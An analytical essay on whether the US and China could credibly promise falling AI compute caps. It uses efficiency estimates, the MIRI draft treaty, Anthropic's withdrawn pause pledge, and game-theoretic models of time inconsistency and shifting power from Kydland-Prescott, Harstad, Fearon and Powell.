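# Time inconsistency and shifting power as obstacles to promised reductions in AI compute

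## What a falling compute cap asks rival states to promise

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that developers may use to train AI systems, or that a state may hold. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would have the United States and China accept such a cap, because chips are easier to track than ideas. But better methods get more out of the same hardware every year, so AI systems can keep improving under a fixed cap. To hold them at a given level, the two governments would have to keep lowering the cap after signing the agreement. No higher authority can make either government carry out these later cuts, so each has to rely on the other's word. Economics and international relations give two reasons why that word may not be reliable. A state may find a cut worth promising now but not worth making when it falls due (time inconsistency), and a state that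 grows stronger in the meantime cannot commit in advance to how it will act then (shifting power).

### Compute, FLOP and why a fixed cap loosens

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "compute" to mean the hardware, software and infrastructure used to develop and run AI. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation, counted over the whole run. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten.

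*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives some sense of scale. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI far smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week for a training run of 10^22 FLOP and about twenty years for one of 10^25 FLOP. Developers reach 10^25 FLOP in months by using thousands of chips at once. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

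Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers usually measure its growth by how much less compute the same capability needs than it did a year earlier. If efficiency grows 3x a year, matching last year's capability takes a third of the compute, so a developer who trains right up to a fixed cap gets, a year later, capability that would previously have taken three times the cap. After three years at that pace, a legal run of 10^25 FLOP yields as much capability as a run of 2.7×10^26 FLOP would have when the cap took effect.

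### How fast efficiency is rising

The familiar figure of 3x a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared the performance of 231 language models with their date and size. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3x, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

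Newer data give much higher estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each score level on a composite of benchmarks, it fits a trend to the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by 16x a year in the median trend and by about 60x in a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. A similar direct check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10x, with single cases between 2x and 400x, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, also gives 10x as a best guess, with an 80% interval of 2x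 to 50x.

Part of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. The MIRI analysis measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Followers have an advantage because they know the capability is possible and can train small models on the output of large ones, a technique known as distillation. How fast better methods improve the world's best models is a separate question and harder to measure. The older 3x figure also covers only pre-training, the long initial phase of a training run, on models up to 2023. It leaves out post-training, the later phase that produces today's "reasoning" models.

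The data are also thin. In the full post on the forum LessWrong, the yearly rate ranges from about 2x to about 30,000x across capability levels, and a commenter took this spread as proof that the method was not very reliable. Developers may also tune later models to the benchmarks, which would make the trend look faster than it is. Yet the same commenter agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the compute needed for one capability level would fall from 3.8×10^24 to around 3×10^23 FLOP within a year, or about 13x.

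Gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the historical gain to a few design changes, above all the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which current language models use. The benefit of that move grows with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. The experiments imply progress of only 2.23x a year at 10^23 FLOP, but that figure requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Ho suspects that better training data explain much of the remainder.

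Catch-up looks like the relevant rate for a cap, because a cap is meant to keep some known or feared capability out of reach, and it weakens as that capability takes less compute to reach. But past catch-up rates may overstate progress under a cap that worked. Developers would have no new, larger models to distil from, and as training runs shrank, they would lose some of the gains that come with scale. Any estimate of how much this would slow progress is guesswork.

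### A worked schedule

Suppose two states agree on a cap of 10^25 FLOP and want to hold capability constant. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the cap must fall to 10^25/*r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 2 years | Cap after 3 years | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 | 3.7×10^23 | 27-fold |
| 6x | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 | 4.6×10^22 | 216-fold |
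| 10x | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 | 1,000-fold |
| 16x | 6.3×10^23 | 3.9×10^22 | 2.4×10^21 | 4,096-fold |
| 60x | 1.7×10^23 | 2.8×10^21 | 4.6×10^19 | 216,000-fold |

Neither state has cut anything on the day of signing, and most of the sacrifice comes in later years, even under the gentlest schedule in the table. A state gives up the AI it could otherwise have had, so raw FLOP, by which the first cut is the largest, is a misleading measure of the sacrifice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. With efficiency gains of 3x a year as well, a state outside any agreement would multiply its effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better methods) by 15 each year, while the effective compute of a state that kept to the schedule would stay constant. The gap would be 15-fold after one year and 3,375-fold after three.

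The rows also differ widely. At 10x a year, the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP in the third year, a week's work for those sixteen chips. At 60x, a single H100 running at full speed would reach the cap in about 13 hours, and it is hard to see how anyone would police that. Negotiators who wrote a timetable into a treaty today would have to choose a row without knowing which one described their situation.

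### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed draft agreement available, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, has fixed thresholds and a procedure for changing them, but no timetable. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit is 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed when the agreement began. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s must move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

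The 10^24 limit is slightly below the compute that leading open models had already used, and the authors chose it partly as a buffer against better algorithms. Starting at 10^24 instead of 10^25 adds about two years to that buffer if efficiency improves by 3x a year, and one year if it improves by 10x.

They do not expect a buffer to be enough, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient AI methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, they argue, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks threefold annually, until ordinary consumer computers become a danger. Starting from sixteen H100s, it falls below a single chip within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of average progress. Restricting research is intrusive, and they say they dislike it. But unless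 algorithmic progress slows, a compute cap has to keep falling to offset it, and if the cap falls fast enough, inspectors eventually can't verify compliance.

The Coalition Technical Body, a specialist staff under a Director-General, initiates reductions in the thresholds. The Director-General can change a threshold at once where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. Each lower cap therefore needs both governments' consent to last, and if either refuses, the previous, higher cap returns. The signatories have promised a starting level and a way of deciding on changes, but no particular cuts. Deciding those later is reasonable, given how little anyone knows about the pace of progress.

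An appendix sketches a path to the agreement in six stages, which the authors offer as a hypothetical scenario:

1. Joint declarations and early research on verification.
2. Secure communication channels, confidential disclosures about high-consequence systems, and advance notice of large training runs.
3. Negotiation of the training ban and trials of the inspection methods.
4. The agreement itself.
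5. Work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.
6. Its eventual development under safeguards.

Nothing limits anybody's compute before stage four. The authors acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Where the diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about a compute cap. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's commerce ministry counted an exchange during that month's trade negotiations as a first AI dialogue (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). The agenda that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out on 10 November covered guarding against shared risks, comparing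 ways of testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

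Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The main result on AI, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Chinese state media reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. Public reports don't make clear whether the dialogue held its own session in November.

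None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute that either government has accepted for itself. Trump told the summit that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI" (his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence), according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The only compute restrictions between the two countries are those the United States imposes on China. Washington decides which chips China may buy, and on 16 November it tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, over Beijing's objections. Together, these developments make up parts of stages one and two of the MIRI path.

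### Promises without an enforcer

States that sign a compute cap cannot rely on courts to enforce it, as companies largely can with a contract. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors can report a violation, but sanctions and any forcible disruption of a data centre are up to the member states. The two most important members are also the ones whose compliance is most in doubt.

A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes, and others therefore believe it. A government may sincerely intend, when it signs, to lower its compute cap from 10^25 to 3.7×10^23 FLOP in three years' time, but its rival will still want to know what that government, or its successor, would gain by doing so in the third year.

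The answer depends on a state's outside option, what it can expect if it leaves the agreement or never joins. Chips, talent and money improve that option, and the likely reaction of other states can make it worse. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that deliberately makes it worse. A state that withdraws loses any right to AI infrastructure, and the remaining members may act against it if it pursues dangerous AI. They concede that similar pressure failed with North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

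A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. At every date, complying must be worth at least as much to each state as leaving, or as staying in and cheating. A deal can meet this condition comfortably at signing and fail it at the third cut. If efficiency has improved by 3x a year and one state makes all three cuts while the other secretly keeps to the original cap of 10^25, the cheating state can train with 27 times as much compute as the compliant one. If efficiency has improved by 10x a year, it can train with a thousand times as much.

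## Time inconsistency: when a promised cut stops being worth making

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when announced but no longer the best when it has to be carried out. The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which is mainly about taxes and inflation. Its argument requires only a policymaker who makes a promise and other people who act on what they expect the policymaker to do later.

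### Houses on a flood plain

Their simplest example is a flood plain where society as a whole would be better off if nobody built houses. Once houses stand there, though, the government's best option is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. So the government would like to announce that it will never build flood defences. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere and the government would never have to spend anything. But people can predict that a sensible government will protect the houses once families live in them, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Only a law against building houses on the flood plain would prevent this.

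Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains if anyone may copy it, but inventors who expect to lose their patents put less work into inventing. Kydland and Prescott also saw the problem in 1970s proposals to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Supporters argued correctly that the tax could not affect investments already made, but companies that expect such taxes invest less in new sources of oil.

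In their definition, a policy is consistent if in every period it is the best choice, given what has already happened and given that policymakers will choose in the same way later. In the two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public responds with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. A government that plans everything at the start chooses π₂ so that

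(∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁) = 0

The first bracket is the effect of the second policy once it is in force. The rest of the formula is the earlier effect of expecting that policy, which works through x₁. By the second period x₁ can no longer change, so a government that chooses afresh sets only the first bracket to zero. The two methods give the same π₂ only if expecting π₂ had no effect on x₁, or if x₁ makes no difference to S. The neglected effect on the flood plain is that people decide not to build houses, and under a compute agreement it would be that a rival decides not to build data centres.

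A government may fully intend to keep a promise that turns out to be time-inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott hold the government's aims fixed and assume that it knows the size and timing of its policies' effects from the start. Both sides can predict on the day of signing that a time-inconsistent promise will be reversed. If a state instead abandons a cut because new research shows that AI is much less dangerous than it feared, neither side could have counted on that when they signed.

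Time inconsistency can also arise without short-sightedness, because a later policymaker who weighs the whole future carefully still has no reason to count the effect that the policy had on people's past expectations.

### A promised cut in numbers

Suppose state A announces today that it will lower its compute cap in three years, and state B is deciding whether to start building large data centres. The numbers in this example are invented. A gains 6 if B holds back. If A makes the cut, it loses 4 in AI capability and gains 2, say from lower electricity bills and fewer accidents.

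| Payoff to A | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the cut | 6 + 2 − 4 = +4 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| A skips the cut | +6 | 0 |

On the day of the announcement, the plan is worth +4 to A if B believes it. Three years later, B has either built or held back, and A can't change that. If A makes the cut now, it loses 4 and gains 2, for a net of −2. In both columns, A does better by 2 if it skips the cut.

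B can also work out that A will be better off skipping the cut. Suppose building is worth 3 to B whatever A does, while holding back is worth 5 if A later makes the cut and 0 if it doesn't. B should then hold back only if it thinks the cut is more than 60% likely. Since B expects no cut, it builds. A then skips the cut but never gets the 6, so A ends up with 0 and B with 3, when they could have had 4 and 5. A promised cut can therefore have no effect today, in the sense that B does what it would have done if A had announced nothing.

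The result is less absolute if B is unsure about A's costs. The cut may turn out to cost A only 1, in which case A will gain by making it. B holds back if it puts the chance of this at 70%, but builds if it puts the chance at 50%. So a promise can persuade B not to build even without enforcement, as long as B thinks there's a good chance that A will want to keep it.

Better inspection alone would not make A's promise credible. Inspectors could tell B in the third year that A had failed to cut, but by then B would have lost three years of building. The delay matters because A benefits from B's restraint before it has to make its own cut. If B could build its data centres overnight, A would lose the 6 as soon as it skipped the cut, so it would make the cut. Any penalty above 2 for skipping would also make the promise credible, even though B's restraint is worth 6 to A.

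### Building up before the next round of talks

A treaty might leave later cuts open, as the MIRI draft does, and have governments agree on each one when the time comes. Governments then have no timetable to break, but each still acts today on what it expects from the next round of talks.

The economist Bård Harstad has studied this problem in climate agreements. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) models countries that emit, invest in technology and sign contracts that limit their emissions but not their investments. They invest too little when the contract is short or close to its end. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, a country that already has the best green technology has less to lose from strict limits, so it bargains from a weak position. Countries that foresee this put off investing. An early draft, *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad 2008), concluded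 that a sequence of short-term agreements makes everyone worse off for this reason.

His remedy is a strict long-term commitment that the parties can renegotiate. According to an article from the University of Oslo, he models this on trade agreements because they don't expire. If talks on a new deal fail, the old commitments still stand, and a country that has invested can meet them comfortably. This strengthens its bargaining position and gives it a reason to invest. In the 2012 model, this kind of renegotiation leads to the best possible levels of both investment and emissions.

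For compute, the equivalent of green technology is anything that makes a lower cap easier to live with, such as ways to get more use out of existing models. The MIRI draft gives states little reason to invest in it. If the two governments fail to agree on a lower cap, the existing, higher cap stays, so the state that has prepared less for a lower cap loses less by refusing it. Harstad's remedy would require a low cap to take effect if they fail to agree, and negotiators would have to guess years ahead how low to set it.

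The incentive is worse if states expect negotiators to base later caps on their holdings. Suppose two states own a million chips each and expect an agreement in two years that halves whatever each then holds. A state that buys another 400,000 chips first will keep 700,000 instead of 500,000, and can use all 1.4 million until then. If both do this, they will have 1.4 million chips between them after the cut instead of one million. This goes beyond Harstad's results, which concern too little investment in clean technology, but in both cases states prepare for the bargain they expect.

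Announcing that only chips bought before today will count has the same weakness as the announcement that nobody will build levees. When the talks open, the extra chips will exist, and their owner can reject any deal that ignores them. The other side may then prefer a generous deal to none. A uniform limit on the size of each training run, like the one in the MIRI draft, avoids much of this problem because owning extra chips doesn't raise the limit.

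In *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, Harstad (2020) studies successive governments within a single country. Politicians who fear losing power may invest in green technology now so that later politicians will have reason to act sustainably. He finds that optimal subsidies are larger for longer-lived technologies and for those further up the supply chain. A government that signed a compute cap could try something similar. In the example above, if it lowered the cost of the cut from 4 to below 2, its successor would want to make the cut. A government that disliked the cap could instead build long-lived data centres and power stations that raised the cost of the cut.

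In Harstad's 2012 model, a contract can set binding emission limits. The model therefore explains how countries behave between agreements, but it can't show whether rivals would keep an agreement that nobody enforces.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withdrew a promise before it fell due. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched levels of AI capability with safeguards and committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

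Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

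Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has that lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though this doesn't commit it to pausing.

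Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, presents it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) mainly as a correction of design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none had. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop, since some competitors would treat it as an opportunity.

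Critics think Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the pledge and that dropping it makes later trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, and that these assurances won a good deal of acceptance for their work. Both men still think it was better to drop an unworkable pledge openly than to pretend to keep it. Williams and Freund, who had never thought a pause likely, are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that the policy always had an escape clause, at first only for extreme emergencies and later for cases where a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

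Parts of this look like time inconsistency. The pledge brought early benefits, winning Anthropic goodwill and leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months. The drawbacks of a pause would come later, and sceptics such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky say they never believed that the company would go through with one. Karnofsky himself expects that companies with little interest in safety would abandon such a pledge once it began to constrain them.

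But Anthropic also says it learned how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and learning something new is a different reason for changing a plan. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the decision each reason explains. The case is also a poor guide to how a treaty would work, because Anthropic could rewrite its policy by itself and no rival had agreed to hold back in return. Under a treaty, if one state skipped a cut, another could skip its own.

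### Reputation and repeated dealings

This ability to respond is the main reason to think promised cuts may have value. In the announced-cut example, A and B deal with each other only once. Suppose instead that they repeat the exchange every year, and that if A ever skips a cut, B stops believing A's promises and builds every year from then on. By skipping a cut, A saves 2 now but gives up a net gain of 4 in every later year.

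Whether A keeps its word then depends on its patience. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value A places today on a gain of 1 next year. The later years of cooperation are worth 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ and so on, which adds up to 4δ/(1 − δ). A makes the cut if this sum is at least 2, and so if δ is at least one third. In general, if skipping a cut saves *c* and each later year of trust is worth *v*, the promise is credible when

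δ ≥ *c* / (*c* + *v*)

This condition is easy to meet in the example. Even if B forgave A after a single year, a δ of one half would be enough. B's threat is also believable, because once B expects no more cuts, building is its best choice.

However, δ depends on more than impatience. It also falls as the relationship becomes more likely to end, for instance because a new government might abandon the agreement or because one side expects to win the AI race outright. A government that values next year at 95% of this one, but sees a 20% chance each year that the relationship will end, has a δ of 0.76. If both sides know which round is the last, reputation gives A no reason to make any of the cuts. A will skip the last cut because it has nothing left to lose, so B will build in that round whatever happened before. A then has nothing to lose by skipping the cut in the round before it, and the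 same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The size of the temptation matters at least as much. If *c* rises to 12 while *v* stays at 4, δ must be at least 0.75, which the government above only just meets. If *c* rises to 36, δ must be at least 0.9, and the government breaks its promise. A falling compute cap could well increase the temptation, because each further cut widens the gap between what a state may train and what it could train outside the agreement. The value of the rival's restraint may rise too, since a more advanced rival is more dangerous. It is unclear which would grow faster, so governments would have to judge this as they went.

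Anthropic's record loosely fits this pattern. The company put in place the safeguards for its middle level of risk, which were demanding but achievable, and Karnofsky attributes much of this to the embarrassment that missing a public goal would have caused. But it withdrew the pledge that could have stopped it from training new models. Concern for its reputation seems to have been enough to make the company keep the easier promise but not the harder one, though a single company is weak evidence.

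Another limit of repetition is that it makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. If B builds every year because it expects no cuts, and A makes no cuts because B builds anyway, neither gains by changing course alone, however patient they are. As a result, two states that start out distrusting each other can go on doing so.

### The same problem between equals

In the announced-cut example, A and B can be equally powerful both when A makes the announcement and three years later, with no change in their chips, talent or prospects outside an agreement. The plan's value still falls from +4 to −2 because B has made its decision in the meantime.

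Kydland and Prescott's problem can arise without rivals. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that they found it in a society of identical households, where nobody has conflicting goals. It can also arise without changes in relative strength, which are a separate reason for promises to fail and have been modelled by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. On the flood plain, the government is always far stronger than the people who build the houses. Two governments could have equal numbers of chips for the whole life of a treaty, and A would still be better off by 2 if it skipped the cut.

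## Shifting power: why a stronger state cannot bind itself in advance

If one of the two governments expects to be much stronger in five years, it may want to promise today that it won't use that strength against the other. Its rival can believe the promise is sincere and still doubt that it will be kept. James Fearon and Robert Powell used models of war to explain why, but their reasoning applies to any costly action a state can take alone to settle a dispute. Powell's general model also covers coups and civil wars. For a compute cap, conflict can mean leaving the agreement and racing, or using sanctions, sabotage or force to stop the other side.

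### Why costly conflict leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states ever fight when both lose something by fighting. Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. The fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70 is therefore better for both than fighting.

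The same holds when one side is stronger. If everything at stake is worth 1, the first state would win with probability *p*, and the two states would lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ by fighting, then both prefer any deal that gives the first state more than *p* − *c*₁ and less than *p* + *c*₂ to fighting. A stronger state can demand a larger share, but as long as fighting brings losses, both states still prefer a range of deals to it.

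Fearon rejects several familiar explanations of war as incomplete. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they fail to settle first. Even if both states expect to gain more from war than it costs, that does not explain why they fight, since a deal could give them those gains without the cost.

Fearon's result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide whatever is at stake. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others might object that this prize can't be shared. Fearon argues that when a prize can't be divided, states can usually make side payments or link it to another issue. He mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

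Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) takes the lottery idea further. If a war would give one side a 60% chance of an indivisible prize, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the war. Both would prefer this beforehand, but the loser of the draw can still fight, so the obstacle is again that neither side can commit itself to accepting the result.

Fearon settles on two main explanations for war. States may know things about their own strength or resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff about them. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to rely on a deal. Powell thinks political scientists have relied too heavily on the first explanation. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the two sides usually have a fair idea of each other's strength.

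### The promise a rising state can't make

Fearon points out that the usual argument for preventive war, that a declining state should attack before it becomes too weak, leaves out the rising state. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it has a strong reason to offer its rival concessions. However, it may not be able to offer enough to prevent an attack.

In his model, the rising state makes a demand each year, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The rising state would win a war with probability *p* this year and with a higher probability, *p*′, in any later year. From next year on, it will therefore demand the most that the declining state would accept rather than fight at the new odds. The rising state can demand little or even nothing this year, but it can't commit itself to the same restraint later.

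The declining state attacks at once if

δ*p*′ − *p* > *c*₂(1 − δ)²

where *c*₂ is its cost of fighting and δ is again the discount factor. Since the states pay for the war once but divide the gains for ever, the right-hand side almost vanishes when they are very patient. Almost any rise is then too much. Powell's version, in which conflict destroys a fixed share of everything that follows, is less fragile.

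In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power, though nobody expected it to invade the United States. A government worried about a rival's AI might likewise be thinking about trade, Taiwan or spheres of influence rather than a surprise attack.

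The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting larger demands, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and there would be no reason to fight now. But both sides know that by next year the declining state will prefer giving in to fighting.

Fearon applies this to the origins of the First World War. Germany and Austria feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat bolder policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon doesn't claim that this problem caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down in July 1914, so their fear of its growth better explains why they took such a large risk than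 why they fought.

The rising state's promise fails because it will later be able to get more than it now promises to accept. This can happen even if it has received nothing in advance, unlike in the announced-cut example, where A's promise failed because B had already held back.

One remedy is for the rising state to remain weaker than it could be. Fearon notes that in the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack. A state whose chip production was growing quickly could sell some of its chips to its rival. Its engineers' skill would be harder to transfer, and a training method would be harder to take back once the rival had learned it.

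### When the deal itself changes who is stronger

In the discussion so far, the shift in power has come from outside the negotiations. States also bargain over things that make them stronger, such as the Golan Heights, high ground between Israel and Syria. A state might be willing to give up such a place if that settled the matter, but doing so would leave it less able to refuse the next demand.

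Fearon's example is the Soviet Union's request in 1939 for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Both countries suffered heavy losses in the war that followed, and Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to commit to asking for nothing more may have caused or contributed to it.

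Compute is a source of power in the same sense. A government with more usable chips can train and run more capable AI, which can help it develop weapons, break into computer networks, strengthen its economy and find more efficient ways to train the next models. These gains improve its outside option, so it can demand better terms when the next cut is due. A cut that reduces one state's capability more than the other's therefore also weakens its position in the next round of talks. Equal cuts from equal positions needn't have this effect, but the United States and China start from unequal ones, and a uniform limit on training runs takes more away from whichever state could have carried out larger runs.

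Chips have one advantage over hilltops because governments can trade them in small amounts. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that bargaining over sources of power needn't end in war if each concession changes the balance only slightly. The state that is gaining takes a little at a time, always leaving its rival indifferent between accepting and fighting. The rival may end up giving away a great deal, but it never does better by going to war.

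War becomes possible if a small concession sharply raises the dissatisfied state's chance of winning, as when the conceded land includes the only mountain pass. The size of the jump needed depends on which state makes the offers. If the dissatisfied state makes them and both states are patient enough, any sudden jump is enough. If its rival makes them, and conflict destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, Powell finds that the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). For example, if conflict destroys a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

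So it matters whether a state's power rises smoothly with its compute. If it does, two governments could adjust their caps in small steps without either being tempted to abandon the agreement. If instead some level of AI gives a decisive advantage, a slightly higher cap could be enough for a state to reach it. The figures on algorithmic efficiency don't settle this, because they measure the compute needed to reach a given test score, and no one can say with much confidence how much military or economic power a given score confers.

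### How large a shift breaks the deal

Powell brings these cases under a single condition. In his model, two states divide a pie of size 1 every year forever. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. The total value of all the pies, seen from today, is B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). (From here on, B stands for this total, not for a state.) At any time, either state can resort to conflict to secure an expected amount for itself, *M*₁ for state 1 or *M*₂ for state 2, but conflict destroys part of the total.

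The derivation takes four steps:

1. To prevent conflict now, state 1 must offer state 2 at least *M*₂(now).
2. The most it can hand over this year is the whole pie, which is worth 1.
3. From next year, state 1 can secure *M*₁(next) through conflict, so nobody will believe a promise to live on less. At most B − *M*₁(next) is left for state 2, and that is worth δ[B − *M*₁(next)] today.
4. The best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − *M*₁(next)]. Since 1 + δB = B, this simplifies to B − δ*M*₁(next).

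If state 2 can get more than this by fighting, state 1 can't buy it off. No deal holds if

*M*₂(now) + δ*M*₁(next) > B

Each state's claim is taken at the moment when it is strongest. If the two claims together exceed everything there is to divide, no offer can satisfy both. Powell himself writes the condition in another form:

δ*M*₁(next) − *M*₁(now) > B − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The left-hand side measures how much state 1's position improves in a year. The right-hand side is the surplus the two states save by avoiding conflict. A deal breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

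As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.9, so that B is 10, and conflict destroys a fifth of everything. The winner takes the remaining 8. If the declining state would win today with probability 0.6, conflict is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to it and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to the rising state. These values sum to 8, so peace saves the two states 2 in total.

Suppose the declining state's chance will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 next year. The rising state could then secure 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by fighting. Its best credible offer today is 10 − 0.9 × 5.6 = 4.96, just above 4.8, so a deal is possible but very one-sided. The rising state must give up at least 84% of this year's pie, and from next year it can take no more than it could have won by fighting.

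If the chance falls to 0.2 instead, the rising state will be able to secure 6.4. The most it can offer now drops to 10 − 0.9 × 6.4 = 4.24, so the declining state does better by fighting now. The declining state breaks even if the chance falls by about 0.32 in one year. As δ approaches 1, that threshold drops to 0.25.

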